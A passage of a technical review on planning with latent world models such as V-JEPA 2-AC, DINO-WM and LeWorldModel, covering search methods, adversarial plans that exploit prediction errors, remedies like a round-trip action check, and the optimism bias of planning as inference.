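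Replanning can correct an action that was too short, but it doesn't help once the system can't recover, for example after a block has fallen off the table. It also doesn't make the planner look further ahead. V-JEPA 2-AC planned one action at a time in its robot tests, and a one-step search doesn't reward moving away from the goal to pick up an object first. For pick-and-place tasks, the researchers therefore supplied three goal images in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place.

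Longer horizons would remove the need for such help, but they enlarge the search and compound the predictor's errors. *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* proves a bound on planning regret (how much worse the chosen plan is than the best one) that grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. In practice, performance can fall much faster. In a comparison in *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), LeWorldModel with CEM reached every goal in a cube-moving task when the goal was 25 steps away, but none at 50 steps.

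### Distance to the goal as the score

V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel all score a plan by the distance in latent space between its predicted outcome and the goal. V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences, and the other two use squared ones. In practice, the systems differ most in how much computation a prediction takes.

| System | Search | Time per plan | Hardware | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
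| DINO-WM | CEM, 100 candidates, 10 rounds | 53 s | A6000 | Zhou and colleagues |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | CEM, 800 candidates, 10 rounds, one action | 16 s | RTX 4090 | *V-JEPA 2* |
| LeWorldModel | CEM, 300 candidates, 30 rounds | 0.41–0.77 s | H100 | Fu and colleagues |
| LeWAM | Learned proposals, 5 gradient steps | 0.016–0.021 s | H100 | Fu and colleagues |

Because the hardware and tasks differ, only large speed ratios are informative. *LeWorldModel* reports planning up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, with better success on Push-T and slightly worse success on the cube task. LeWorldModel is faster mainly because it compresses each frame into one vector of 192 numbers, while DINO-WM keeps a vector for every patch.

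V-JEPA 2-AC has the strongest evidence from real robots. Its developers tested it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, with ten trials per task in each. On average, it grasped a cup in 65% of trials and a box in 25%, compared with 15% and 0% for Octo, a policy that imitates demonstrations. It completed pick-and-place in 80% of trials with the cup and 65% with the box, compared with Octo's 15% and 10%. These rates are imprecise because there were so few trials, but V-JEPA 2-AC outperformed Octo in both laboratories.

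The same researchers also planned with Cosmos, a model that generates video. With 80 candidates per round, it took four minutes to choose an action, about 150 times as long per candidate as V-JEPA 2-AC. Cosmos completed none of its pick-and-place trials, while V-JEPA 2-AC completed 80% with the cup and 50% with the box in the same laboratory. These results support LeCun's argument about wasted detail, but Cosmos had a tenth as many candidates to choose from, so the test doesn't show which model predicts better.

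### Energies over transitions, trajectories and actions

An energy function can replace both the predictor and the distance. An early planner of this kind comes from Du, Lin and Mordatch (2019), in *Model-Based Planning with Energy-Based Models*. Their network gives an energy E(s_t, s_{t+1}) to a pair of successive states, with no action in it. Planning means using MPPI to find a sequence of states that minimises

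Σ E(s_t, s_{t+1}) + (s_T − g)²

where g is the goal. A separate inverse dynamics model then works out which action leads from each state to the next. To avoid a new obstacle, one adds an energy term for it.

On a simulated seven-jointed arm, the planner scored −3,782 when its energy model learned online. The score is the negative of the summed distance to the target. A network that predicts the next state from the action scored −9,360. The advantage nearly disappeared when both models learned in advance from the same random data (−9,569 and −10,326), so it seems to come more from how the energy model learns online than from how it plans. These runs used the simulator's true inverse dynamics. With a fitted version, the planner's online score fell to −4,694.

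The sum of energies leaves out the normalising constants Z(s_t), and the plan determines which of them apply. The courier example showed the same flaw. The sum is a valid energy for a whole trajectory, but it doesn't correspond to the product of the one-step probabilities, and it favours states whose raw weights happen to be large.

Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025), in *Planning as Descent*, avoid the problem by learning one energy for the whole trajectory from the start. Their network takes the past states, the goal, a number for how soon to reach it, and a candidate sequence z of future latent states. Planning starts from a noisy sequence and repeats

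z ← p(z − η ∇E(z))

where p is a small network that moves the result back towards latent states that real observations could produce. Without p, training became unstable. During training, the system corrupts a recorded future, refines it by the same descent, and compares the result with the original. The energy therefore learns to give useful slopes along the paths that the planner will follow, which an energy trained only to tell good from bad need not have.

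The system refines several candidates with different arrival times, keeps a low-energy one, and decodes actions from it. It succeeded in 95% of trials on a benchmark where a simulated arm moves one cube, compared with 68% for the best earlier method trained on the same narrow expert demonstrations. Noisy, suboptimal training data improved success further. A method that only imitated its data would be unlikely to improve with worse data, but results from one-cube tasks are little evidence of how well the system would handle long plans with many parts.

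The most modest use of an energy function is to score actions alone. EBT-Policy (2025), a robot controller, does this. It scores how well an action fits the current observation but doesn't predict the action's consequences, so it is a policy and not a world model. *Metacognitive Reasoning in Energy Based Models using Instance Based Learning Theory* (2026) describes how energy-based transformers, the family of networks EBT-Policy belongs to, produce an output. They start with several random candidates, update each one over a number of gradient steps, and select the one with the lowest energy. The number of steps can vary, so hard decisions can get more computation.

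An energy over actions can keep two good options apart, as at the fork in the road. *Revisiting Energy Based Models as Policies* (2023) found that such energies can compete with other generative policies when the network is trained to pick the demonstrated action out of a set of decoys. *Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) reported less favourable results. It ran EBT-Policy on the RoboMimic manipulation tasks and measured 78.8% average success, compared with 91.2% for Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by removing noise. On the hardest task, hanging up a tool, the figures were 58.6% and 77.2%. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who had less reason to tune EBT-Policy than their own system.

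### Making the search easier

Latent distance can be a poor guide when a wall separates the agent from its goal. Two points on opposite sides of the wall look nearly the same to a camera and may be close in latent space, but the way between them leads through a distant door. The planner then moves the agent up against the wall and stops, because every step towards the door increases the latent distance to the goal.

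Destrade and colleagues train the encoder so that distance in latent space approximates the number of steps to the goal, with discounting for distant goals. In reinforcement learning, the negative of this distance is a value function. A goal just behind the wall is then far away, and each step toward the door reduces the distance. They also tried a quasi-distance, which can differ in each direction between two points.

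With MPPI as the planner, in the wall task with small steps, the quasi-distance version reached the goal in 71% of trials, compared with 55% for the best ordinary JEPA. With larger steps, the figures were 96% and 89%. In mazes they were 63% and 54%, but with only 80 trials that gap could be due to chance. Training one representation for both prediction and value did worse than training the encoder on value alone and fitting the predictor afterwards. The method is least reliable for distant goals, where the training data are sparse and the value function is nearly flat.

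Other methods change the geometry in other ways. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (2026) describes two methods. One straightens latent trajectories so that straight-line distance better matches distance along the path. The other leaves the world model unchanged and learns a new ranking of end states from recorded trajectories. GeoWorld (2026) adds a hyperbolic space on top of V-JEPA 2. The volume of such a space grows exponentially with distance from its centre, which suits branching futures. According to *ProWorld* (2026), GeoWorld trains its imagined runs to have low energy in that space and adds a penalty based on the triangle inequality, under which a direct route should never be longer than a detour.

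The other remedy is to start the search from better candidates. Fu and colleagues' system, LeWAM, trains a latent predictor together with a policy that generates action sequences from noise. During planning, the policy proposes a few actions, the predictor estimates the next state, and the policy continues from there. Gradient descent then refines all the candidates, with a small penalty for moving far from the original proposals, and the planner picks the one with the best score. On Push-T, success stopped improving after five gradient steps.

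LeWAM raised average success on contact-rich tasks from 28.6% for earlier JEPA planning to 89.7%. For goals 100 steps away, it raised the average over four tasks from 10.9% to 46.2%. Its success on these tasks ranged from 82% for moving a cube to 3.3% for a button puzzle. Each figure comes from 50 episodes with each of three random seeds.

Undirected search handles contact badly. In a task where two arms transfer an object, LeWorldModel with CEM succeeded in 2.8% of trials, about the same as random actions. The same controls also revealed a flaw in the cube benchmark. When the goal was 25 steps away, an arm that did nothing passed 42.7% of trials, because the cube was often already close enough to its target. Fu and colleagues added a condition on the gripper's position, which cut this rate to 2.7%.

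Much of LeWAM's gain comes from the policy rather than the search. The policy alone averaged 86.7% on four tasks, and planning added 14.7 percentage points on Push-T. The goals are frames from recorded trajectories, which suits a policy trained to reproduce such recordings. The team ran only the policy on physical robots, so the planner's benefit there is unknown.

Another 2026 system with the same name searches over the noise fed into a diffusion policy, so every candidate is something the policy might do. *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026) reports that this search improves average performance but that planning is still slow. Proposals restrict the search to familiar behaviour. This makes it harder to find plans that exploit errors in the model, but also harder to find good plans unlike anything in the training data.

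### One predicted future per plan

These planners assume one predicted future for each action sequence. DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC, LeWorldModel and LeWAM run a deterministic predictor and compare its single end point with the goal. *VJEPA* (2026), which proposes a probabilistic alternative, states that existing JEPA world models do not account for uncertainty over future latent states. Planners that search over states make a stronger assumption. They can choose any future with a plausible energy score, so they can treat a lucky outcome as one the agent can bring about.

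Value-guided planning has the same problem because its training gives extra weight to the best outcomes in the data. Destrade and colleagues acknowledge that their method is biased in random environments. The likelihood score of Hu and colleagues does allow for several futures. It needs only one forward pass per candidate and noise draw, without running the predictor step by step. In the limit of the highest noise level, their score reduces to latent distance, because the noised goal contains no information and the network can only return the average future.

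*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) drops the assumption. Its version of CEM searches over pairs of plans, each with a main plan and an alternative. It scores each pair on eight sampled futures, which it sorts into two groups at the point where the plans branch. With 300 pairs per round and 15 rounds, one search uses 36,000 sampled futures, and the world model must be able to generate them.

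## Telling a working plan from one that exploits the model

A planner chooses plans by the scores the model predicts, without access to their true scores. A plan can score well because it leads to the goal or because the model overrates it, and the search keeps it either way. The longer the search runs, the more likely it is to find a plan that the model overrates.

Suppose 1 candidate in 100 works, and 1 in 1,000 fails but scores higher than any working plan. The model ranks all other failing plans below the working ones. A planner that returns its best-scoring candidate gets a working plan 9% of the time with 10 candidates and 70% of the time with 300. With 3,000 candidates this falls to 5%, because the planner almost always draws at least one failing plan that outscores the working ones.

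An adversarial plan is one that the model predicts will succeed but that fails when carried out. The name comes from adversarial examples, which are images optimised until a classifier confidently mislabels them. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) described planning as "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In its example, a planner had to raise the output of a simulated chemical reactor. The planner chose abrupt valve changes that the model rated highly but that pushed the pressure over its 300 kPa limit in the simulation itself.

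You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, prove a bound on the damage. Let D(u) be the true cost of plan u, D̂(u) its predicted cost, and g the largest gap between the two over all the plans the planner considers. If the planner picks û and the best plan is u*, then

D(û) ≤ D̂(û) + g ≤ D̂(u*) + g ≤ D(u*) + 2g

The middle step holds because û has the lowest predicted cost. The chosen plan is therefore at most 2g worse than the best one. Underestimates cause most of the harm because the search favors plans with low predicted cost. An overestimate matters only if it causes the search to pass over the good plans.

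A low prediction error on held-out data doesn't guarantee a small g, because the planner tries actions that lead away from the data. You et al. trained three copies of a model for Push-T whose validation losses were within 10% of their average, yet their planning success ranged from 78% to 92%. Across all their runs, the rank correlation between validation loss and success was 0.024. That estimate is imprecise, with only three seeds per setting, but it doesn't support the usual practice of choosing the model with the lowest loss.

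### How often planners lose a working plan

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect by carrying out the planner's current plan after every iteration of a search. On the Wall task, where an agent must pass through a door into another room, they ran CEM with DINO-WM on 148 problems. Success peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost fell throughout, while the true cost rose after iteration 11.

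With LeWorldModel, success fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task. CEM lost more working plans than these net drops show. On Cube, it had a working plan at some iteration for 152 of 200 problems, but its final plan failed on 25 of those 152 (16%). Tian and colleagues call this percentage the adversarial rate.

They tested thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, including a third released model, JEPA-WM. Seven of the combinations failed on 14% to 68% of the problems they had previously solved. The last column of the table gives success with the round-trip check, a repair explained below.

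| Model | Task | Planner | Solved, then lost | Final success | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 75 of 111 (68%) | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 64 of 122 (52%) | 39% | 76% |
| LeWorldModel | Reacher | CEM | 64 of 137 (47%) | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 35 of 110 (32%) | 56% | 94% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | MPPI | 25 of 151 (17%) | 62% | 72% |
| LeWorldModel | Cube | CEM | 25 of 152 (16%) | 64% | 79% |
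| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 15 of 104 (14%) | 71% | 75% |
| LeWorldModel | Push-T | CEM | 15 of 178 (8%) | 82% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | CEM | 12 of 165 (7%) | 77% | 81% |
| LeWorldModel | TwoRoom | MPPI | 13 of 185 (7%) | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 3 of 48 (6%) | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0 of 46 (0%) | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0 of 50 (0%) | 100% | 92% |

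Some of the lower rates may be jitter, since a plan that ends near the edge of the success zone can drift in and out of it. On Wall, though, there is direct evidence that the planner exploits the model's errors. Tian and colleagues executed 50 candidates from the same iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. On average, 85% of the predicted cost difference between two candidates was a real difference at iteration 10, but only 44% was at iteration 20, so by then CEM was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

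DINO-WM with CEM has its highest adversarial rate on Wall, partly because the released training data is faulty. In that data, the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both, so it predicts only half the true change in position, and the adversarial plans exploit this error with oversized actions. Retraining on corrected positions cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 5%. The validation loss looked normal, so a team that relied on it would have missed the fault.

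Earlier work had found CEM fairly robust. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* compared the predicted distance to the goal with the distance in the simulator on PointMaze, and found a growing gap for gradient descent but almost none for CEM. Tian and colleagues also found that CEM lost nothing on PointMaze. CEM's robustness seems to depend on the model and task.

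### Why the model's own predictions don't reveal the failures

Adversarial plans would be easier to detect if a score computed from the model marked them as unusual. Tian and colleagues tried several scores on problems that CEM had solved at some iteration, to see how well each one separated later plans that failed from those that still worked. They report the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. A score that does no better than guessing has an AUROC of 0.5.

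Predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted end state to the nearest training example reached 0.47 and 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 and 0.63. The planner has optimised the prediction to look as if the plan reaches the goal, and in nearly all the failing plans the predicted end state was as close to the training data as a real image would be.

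The actions are a little more informative, at least on Wall, where the share outside the training range reached 63%. Clipping every sampled action to that range cut the adversarial rate on Wall from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On Cube, the adversarial rate stayed at 16% because only 3% of actions had left the range. The individual actions there are ordinary, but the model mispredicts their combined effect. Clipping also lowered success slightly on Cube and from 77% to 70% on TwoRoom.

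### Testing a planner

Although no score reliably identifies a single adversarial plan, an engineer with a simulator can measure how often a planner produces them:

1. Take about 50 pairs of starts and goals that play no part in the final evaluation.
2. Run the planner once on each, with its usual budget, and save its plan after every iteration.
3. Carry out every saved plan from the original start.
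4. Count the problems that at least one plan solves.
5. Among those, count the problems that the final plan fails, and divide.

The result is the adversarial rate. In the ten cases where Tian and colleagues had separate problems for a first look, the rates fell into the same two groups as in the full test, above 10% and below 8%. An estimate from so few problems is still rough. If 40 problems are solved at some point and the true rate is 10%, the planner will typically lose between two and six of them. A sample of this size is enough to distinguish a rate of 50% from 5%, but not 14% from 8%.

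The procedure also assumes that the same plan always has the same result. On the courier's shortcut, luck alone could make a plan succeed after one iteration and fail after the next, so each plan would need many runs.

A planner with a low adversarial rate can still be bad, because it may never find the working plans. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie et al., 2026) estimates how many failures the search causes. The world models take actions in blocks of five, but the released CEM samples every action independently, so the random moves within a block largely cancel out. Yin and colleagues instead sampled one action per block and repeated it five times. With the same models, cost functions and search budget, failures fell from 135 to 61 in 1,188 episodes. A different search could therefore have avoided at least 55% of the original failures, with a lower confidence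 limit of 38%. These include both failures where the search missed a good plan and failures where it wrongly preferred a bad one.

One can tell a working plan from one that exploits the model by comparing the final plan's predicted cost with the cost of the state it actually reaches. When CEM used repeated actions on 24 Push-T tasks, the median predicted cost was 0.075 and the median actual cost was 0.081. For another planner, NG, the medians were 0.132 and 0.535, so the model's predictions for its plans were far too low. Over a third of NG's five-step movements were outside the range of the training data, compared with 0.7% for CEM. NG returns the single best-scoring candidate, whereas CEM returns the average of its elites, which smooths out extreme actions. Averaging is an easy precaution, but it isn't sufficient, since the CEM plans that failed on Wall were also averages.

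### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Unlike an adversarial image, a plan includes actions that the model's prediction can be checked against. If the model predicts that a cart will move 10 cm after pushes that add up to 3 cm, the prediction is wrong. The round-trip check of Tian and colleagues tests for such mismatches. A small inverse-dynamics network g takes two consecutive latent states and estimates the actions between them. The planner then compares this estimate with the planned actions.

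The estimate can't recover each action, because many sequences connect the same two states. Pushes of 1, 0, 2, −1 and 1 cm move the cart 3 cm, and so do five pushes of 0.6 cm. A network given only the start and end states can learn to predict the sum, but its best prediction for each push is an average. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96% of the variance in the block sums, while a version that predicted single actions did no better than always predicting the mean action.

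Comparing single actions would therefore penalise good plans. If the network guesses 0.6 cm for every push in the uneven sequence, the squared errors add up to 5.2, even though the predicted movement is exactly right. Comparing sums gives an error of zero. For a plan with H blocks, the mismatch is

r = (1/H) Σ ‖g(ẑ_t, ẑ_{t+1}) − s_t‖²

where ẑ_t is the predicted state before block t and s_t is the sum of the planned actions in that block. The planner then ranks candidates by

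predicted cost + β · (σ_cost/σ_r) · r

where σ_cost and σ_r are the standard deviations of the predicted cost and the mismatch across the current candidates. Dividing by them puts the two terms on the same scale, so only β needs tuning. The world model itself stays unchanged. The extra network trained in 4.5 minutes for Wall and 15 minutes for Cube, and added 0.2% and 3.1% to planning time.

On Wall, the check raised CEM's success from 39% to 76% and cut its adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. Success rose most for MPPI with JEPA-WM, from 56% to 94%. These figures are for a single plan carried out without correction. With replanning, success rose from 70% to 81% on Cube, but only from 88% to 89% on Wall. The standard Wall protocol stops each search after 10 iterations, before the plans deteriorate, and lets the agent recover with a second plan.

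The check relies on the model's predictions, but it still works because it compares them with the actions. It only needs to rank adversarial candidates below working ones for the same problem, which is easier than detecting whether a plan is adversarial.

*ACID* (Seo, Kim and Kwak, 2026) introduces a similar penalty based on single actions and reports better planning across four world models and six tasks. The two methods have the same target when a model predicts a new state after every action. *Is the Future Compatible?* (Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues, 2026) also chooses between plans by how consistent their actions are with the predicted states, and improves success on two robot benchmarks without further training.

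The round-trip check raised success by only four points on Reacher, where the actions are joint torques that don't simply add up. It brought no significant gain to planners with a low adversarial rate, and success with JEPA-WM on Push-T fell from 67% to 52%. Longer search can also make the check less effective. On Wall, doubling the search to 60 iterations lowered success with the check from 76% to 65%.

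The check also cannot detect an error that both networks share. If every training run took place on a dry floor, the predicted movement of a cart will match its planned pushes, but the cart will still slide past its target on a wet floor.

### Other remedies

Tian and colleagues compared several alternatives on the same Wall problems, again without replanning.

| Method | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
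| CEM, twice as many iterations | 28% |
| CEM as released | 39% |
| CEM, three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Actions clipped to the training range | 52% |
| Search stopped early | 56% |
| Penalty for disagreement among five predictors | 61% |
| Read-back of single actions | 64% |
| Round-trip check on block sums | 76% |
| Model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

Stopping early adds no computation at planning time, but someone has to execute plans beforehand to find the right iteration. It also helped less on Cube, reaching 68% compared with 79% for the check.

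A planner can use an ensemble to penalise plans on which several models disagree. This fails when the models make the same mistake, which is likely if they all learn from the same faulty data. Averaging the models' predictions is an alternative. *EfficientTDMPC* (2026) averages the returns predicted by several dynamics and value networks, and found that the planner's expected advantage then matched the simulator more closely than when it used one network of each kind. Adding a penalty for uncertainty while acting did not improve results on four humanoid tasks.

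Boney and colleagues penalise unfamiliar plans instead. They add noise to recorded sequences of states and actions and train a network to remove it. During planning, the penalty for a sequence x is ‖d(x) − x‖², where d(x) is the network's cleaned-up version of x. In theory, d(x) − x is proportional to the gradient of the log density of the noisy data, so the penalty is large where a small change would make the sequence much more familiar.

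In the simulated Half-cheetah running task, gradient-based planning failed completely without the penalty but reached an average return of 12,796 with it. CEM's return rose from 10,955 to 12,967, but this gain is uncertain because results varied by about 3,000 in both cases. The penalty also discourages good plans that are merely new. It scores actions and states together, unlike a novelty score for end states, so it might catch some of the failures on Cube, but Tian and colleagues didn't include it in their comparison.

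Retraining can make the model harder to exploit. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* tried two methods. The first runs the planner's plans in a simulator and adds the true results to the training data, but it left success with gradient descent unchanged at 76% on Push-T and 80% on Wall. The second needs no simulator. It shifts each recorded state and action slightly in the direction that most increases the prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome anyway. This smooths the objective that the planner descends. Gradient descent then reached 96% on Wall with replanning, compared with 82% for CEM on the original model. Performance gets worse if the shifts are too large.

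Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, add a second description of the goal. Their planner, LEAP, decodes the predicted latent state into numbers such as positions, and minimises

‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² + 10 · E_terminal

where ẑ_H is the predicted end state and z_g the encoded goal. E_terminal is the average squared error between the decoded numbers and those of the goal, taken over the last two predictions. A plan must therefore match the goal in both descriptions.

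LEAP raised average success on four tasks from 77.5% for LeWorldModel with CEM to 94.8%. Most of this gain comes from parts of the planner other than the decoder term, including a trained network that proposes the initial actions and gradient steps that refine them. In a separate comparison over 50 trials per task, the same planner reached 91.0% with the latent distance alone and 96.5% with the decoder term added. To use the decoder term, someone must supply the goal as numbers. The term can detect an end state that only resembles the goal in latent space, but it can't detect a wrong prediction of where the actions lead, because the decoder reads the same predicted state.

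### When a lower energy gives a worse answer

The same problem can occur without physical actions, when a model searches for the answer to a puzzle by minimising a learned energy. *Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) trained a network to encode small logic formulas and decode an assignment of true and false to their five variables. Decoding the encoder's output directly satisfied about 95% of clauses. Minimising the energy first, over a sequence of eight latent states, reduced this to about 56%. That is below the 88% or so that random guessing should satisfy, since each clause has three parts and needs only one to be true.

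Johansson's main explanation is that the decoder was trained only on the encoder's outputs, while the search moved into regions absent from its training data. The energy function had also learned to recognise plausible sequences of latent states, with no information about whether the decoded answer was correct. The evidence is limited. The system failed on the other two tasks even without the search, in one plot accuracy stays flat as the energy falls, and Johansson hasn't yet tested the proposed fixes.

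*Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite result on hard Sudoku puzzles. Its model also descends a learned energy over latent states, but it trains on the states its own descent reaches. An additional loss trains it to settle when the answer is right and keep moving when it is wrong. Accuracy rose with further descent steps, even past the number used in training, and reached 99.4% with a single attempt. In a comparable version without the additional loss, accuracy instead dropped from 99.0% to 45.3%. Some runs still settle on wrong answers, though choosing the lowest-energy answer from five attempts raised accuracy to 99.9%.

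A longer search therefore needn't make answers worse if the training data covers the kinds of candidates the search reaches and labels them correctly. Sudoku answers are easy to label because a program can check each one. The label for a physical plan comes from carrying it out.

### Without a simulator

The adversarial-rate test runs the agent 30 times from the same start on each problem and lets it fail, which makes 1,500 runs for 50 problems. A real robot can seldom return to exactly the same state, and carrying out a delivery van's plan just to see whether it ends in a collision would be unacceptable. Many real systems also lack an accurate simulator. Boney and colleagues explain that building one can be expensive even for a well-understood process, that its state is hard to match to that of the real system, and that the system changes as parts wear out.

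Testing plans in an approximate simulator only shows how they fare in that simulator. If the world model learned from the same simulator, the two may share errors. For example, if both treat an icy road as dry, the adversarial rate would be zero for plans that skid off the real road.

A team without a simulator can compare predicted and actual costs for the plans its system carries out. The comparison can reveal that the model is overrating plans, but only after they fail, and it doesn't show whether an earlier iteration had a better plan. The team can also train the round-trip check from recorded data alone, but it can't easily tell whether the check will help, because Tian and colleagues used simulated runs both to set β and to identify the planners that needed repair.

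Even a perfect simulator gives limited assurance about rare failures. CEM lost none of its 50 solved problems on PointMaze, but its true loss rate could still be as high as about 6%.

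## Averaging over outcomes that cannot be drawn

Most of the planners described so far give each plan one predicted result and score that. If a plan can end well or badly, its value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. A planner with a generator can estimate this average by simulating the plan a thousand times and taking the mean return.

A score-only model cannot generate runs to average. It can only score a whole trajectory, actions and outcomes together. A search for trajectories that are both plausible and rewarding therefore picks lucky outcomes along with the actions, even though the planner controls only the actions.

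### How luck gets into the plan

Let τ be a trajectory of states and actions, and R(τ) its total reward. Before the reward plays any part, the trajectory has probability

p₀(τ) = Π π₀(a_t | s_t) · P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

where π₀ is a prior over actions and P describes how the world responds to them. Planning as inference tilts this distribution towards reward,

q(τ) = p₀(τ) · exp(R(τ)/λ) / Z

and takes its actions from q.

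The effect on the dynamics appears when one works backwards from the end of the trajectory. Let V(s) be the value that this method assigns to state s. Under q, the probability that action a leads from s to s′ is

q(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, a) · exp(V(s′)/λ) / E[exp(V(s′)/λ)]

where E is the average under the true dynamics. States with good prospects become more likely than they really are. With r(s, a) as the immediate reward, the action's value is

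Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + λ log E[exp(V(s′)/λ)]

whereas the correct rule uses the plain average:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The logarithmic version is never lower than the plain average, and one excellent outcome can dominate it. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains the difference as an assumption that the agent can alter the dynamics, with a penalty of λ times the KL divergence between the altered dynamics and the true ones.

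*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference. Therefore, neither a better sampler nor a perfect world model with a known Z(s, a) for every action will remove it.

### A gamble with an expected return of −8

Suppose a gamble pays +10 with probability 0.1 and −10 otherwise, while a safe action always pays 5. The gamble's expected return is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8. With λ = 1 and equal priors, its total weight under q is

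0.5 × (0.1 × e¹⁰ + 0.9 × e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 1,101

and the safe action's is 0.5 × e⁵ ≈ 74. Trajectory-level inference therefore chooses the gamble with probability 1,101/1,175, or about 94%. Given that it gambles, q puts the chance of losing at about 1 in 54 million, when the true chance is 9 in 10. A planner that acts on q loses about 7.2 per decision on average.

| Value of an action | Gamble | Safe action | Chance of gambling |
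|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic: log E[exp(V)] | 7.7 | 5 | 94% |
| Correct: E[V] | −8 | 5 | 1 in 440,000 |
| Pessimistic: −log E[exp(−V)] | −9.9 | 5 | 1 in 2.9 million |

The pessimistic row comes from a problem that Dai and Du describe, in which an adversary shifts the dynamics towards bad outcomes under the same KL penalty. A cautious planner might choose this row on purpose.

The optimistic value hardly depends on how bad the loss is. If the loss were −1,000,000 instead of −10, the gamble would still score 7.7, because the exponential of a large negative number is practically zero. The courier's collisions barely affect the optimistic value for the same reason. If an on-time delivery is worth 10, a late one 0 and a collision −100, the shortcut is worth −16 on average and the main road about 8.9, but their optimistic values are 9.1 and 9.9. With equal priors, a courier who follows q takes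 the shortcut on 31% of trips, and would still do so if a collision were worth −100,000.

More chance events can affect the outcome of a longer plan. A plan that yields a reward of 20 if ten coin tosses all come up heads, and 0 otherwise, has an expected value of about 0.02 but an optimistic value of 13.

Raising the temperature λ reduces the bias but makes the planner's choices more random. Below about λ = 2.2, trajectory-level inference is optimistic enough to prefer the gamble, though the gamble is 13 points worse than the safe action. At λ = 10 it prefers the safe action but still gambles 27% of the time, compared with 21% for the correct rule.

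Planners that have a simulator can make the same mistake. If MPPI runs a random simulator once per candidate and weights each run by exp(R/λ), the few winning gambles get nearly all the weight, and the plan is again weighted 94% towards gambling. The fix is to run each candidate several times and average its returns before taking the exponential.

### When optimism is harmless

The bias vanishes when the dynamics are deterministic. Each action then has only one possible next state, so log E[exp(V)] and E[V] both equal that state's value.

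For this to hold, the state must include everything that affects the outcome. A car may obey deterministic physics, but its motion will look random to a planner that cannot observe ice on the road. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) gives driving and conversation as examples of tasks that may be random for this reason. The learned model must also be deterministic. If its energy spreads probability over several next states when only one can occur, a search over trajectories will pick the most favorable one.

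Optimism also does no harm if it raises every action's value by the same amount, because the ranking stays the same. For normally distributed returns, the increase is the variance divided by 2λ, so actions whose returns have equal variance keep their order. The planner can also use q only to propose actions, as long as something else then estimates their true average returns.

A courier who tries an unfamiliar road learns whether it is fast, which may justify some optimism about unknown roads. The same reasoning doesn't justify optimism about luck, because losing a gamble repeatedly doesn't improve its odds.

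### Planners that mistake luck for skill

Paster and his coauthors demonstrated the error in planners that learn from recorded behaviour. A return-conditioned planner, such as the Decision Transformer, learns to predict which action people or programs took, given the state they were in and the return that followed. To use it, the user specifies a high return and carries out the predicted action. This conditions the joint distribution of actions and outcomes on a good outcome, much as q does.

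In the simplest test, one action always pays 1. A second pays 1 half of the time but loses 2.5 on average. The training data contain both equally often, along with a third action that is also a losing gamble. Among the recorded cases that paid 1, two-thirds came from the safe action and one-third from the second. A planner conditioned on a return of 1 copies these proportions and earns −0.17 on average. More data doesn't help, because the proportions are already exact.

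Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a perfect fit, such a planner reliably achieves its goal if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the probabilities of the next states unchanged. Conditioning on a high return usually changes them. For example, knowing that a gambler won reveals how the bet came out.

Their method, ESPER, replaces the return with a quantity that passes it:

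1. Sort the recorded trajectories into clusters whose labels help to predict the actions but don't help to predict how the world responds.
2. Compute the average return in each cluster.
3. Train the planner to predict actions from the state and this average.

For the gamble above, the clusters would be "gambled", with an average of −8, and "played safe", with an average of 5, so someone who asked for 5 would get the safe action. The table compares each method's best performance on three random tasks where a perfect policy scores 1. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) is an established method that estimates average values directly.

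| Task | Conditioned on return | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, random opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Each method had only three training runs, but most of the gaps are several times the variation between runs. CQL's low score in Connect Four shows that avoiding the luck error isn't enough if the value estimates are poor.

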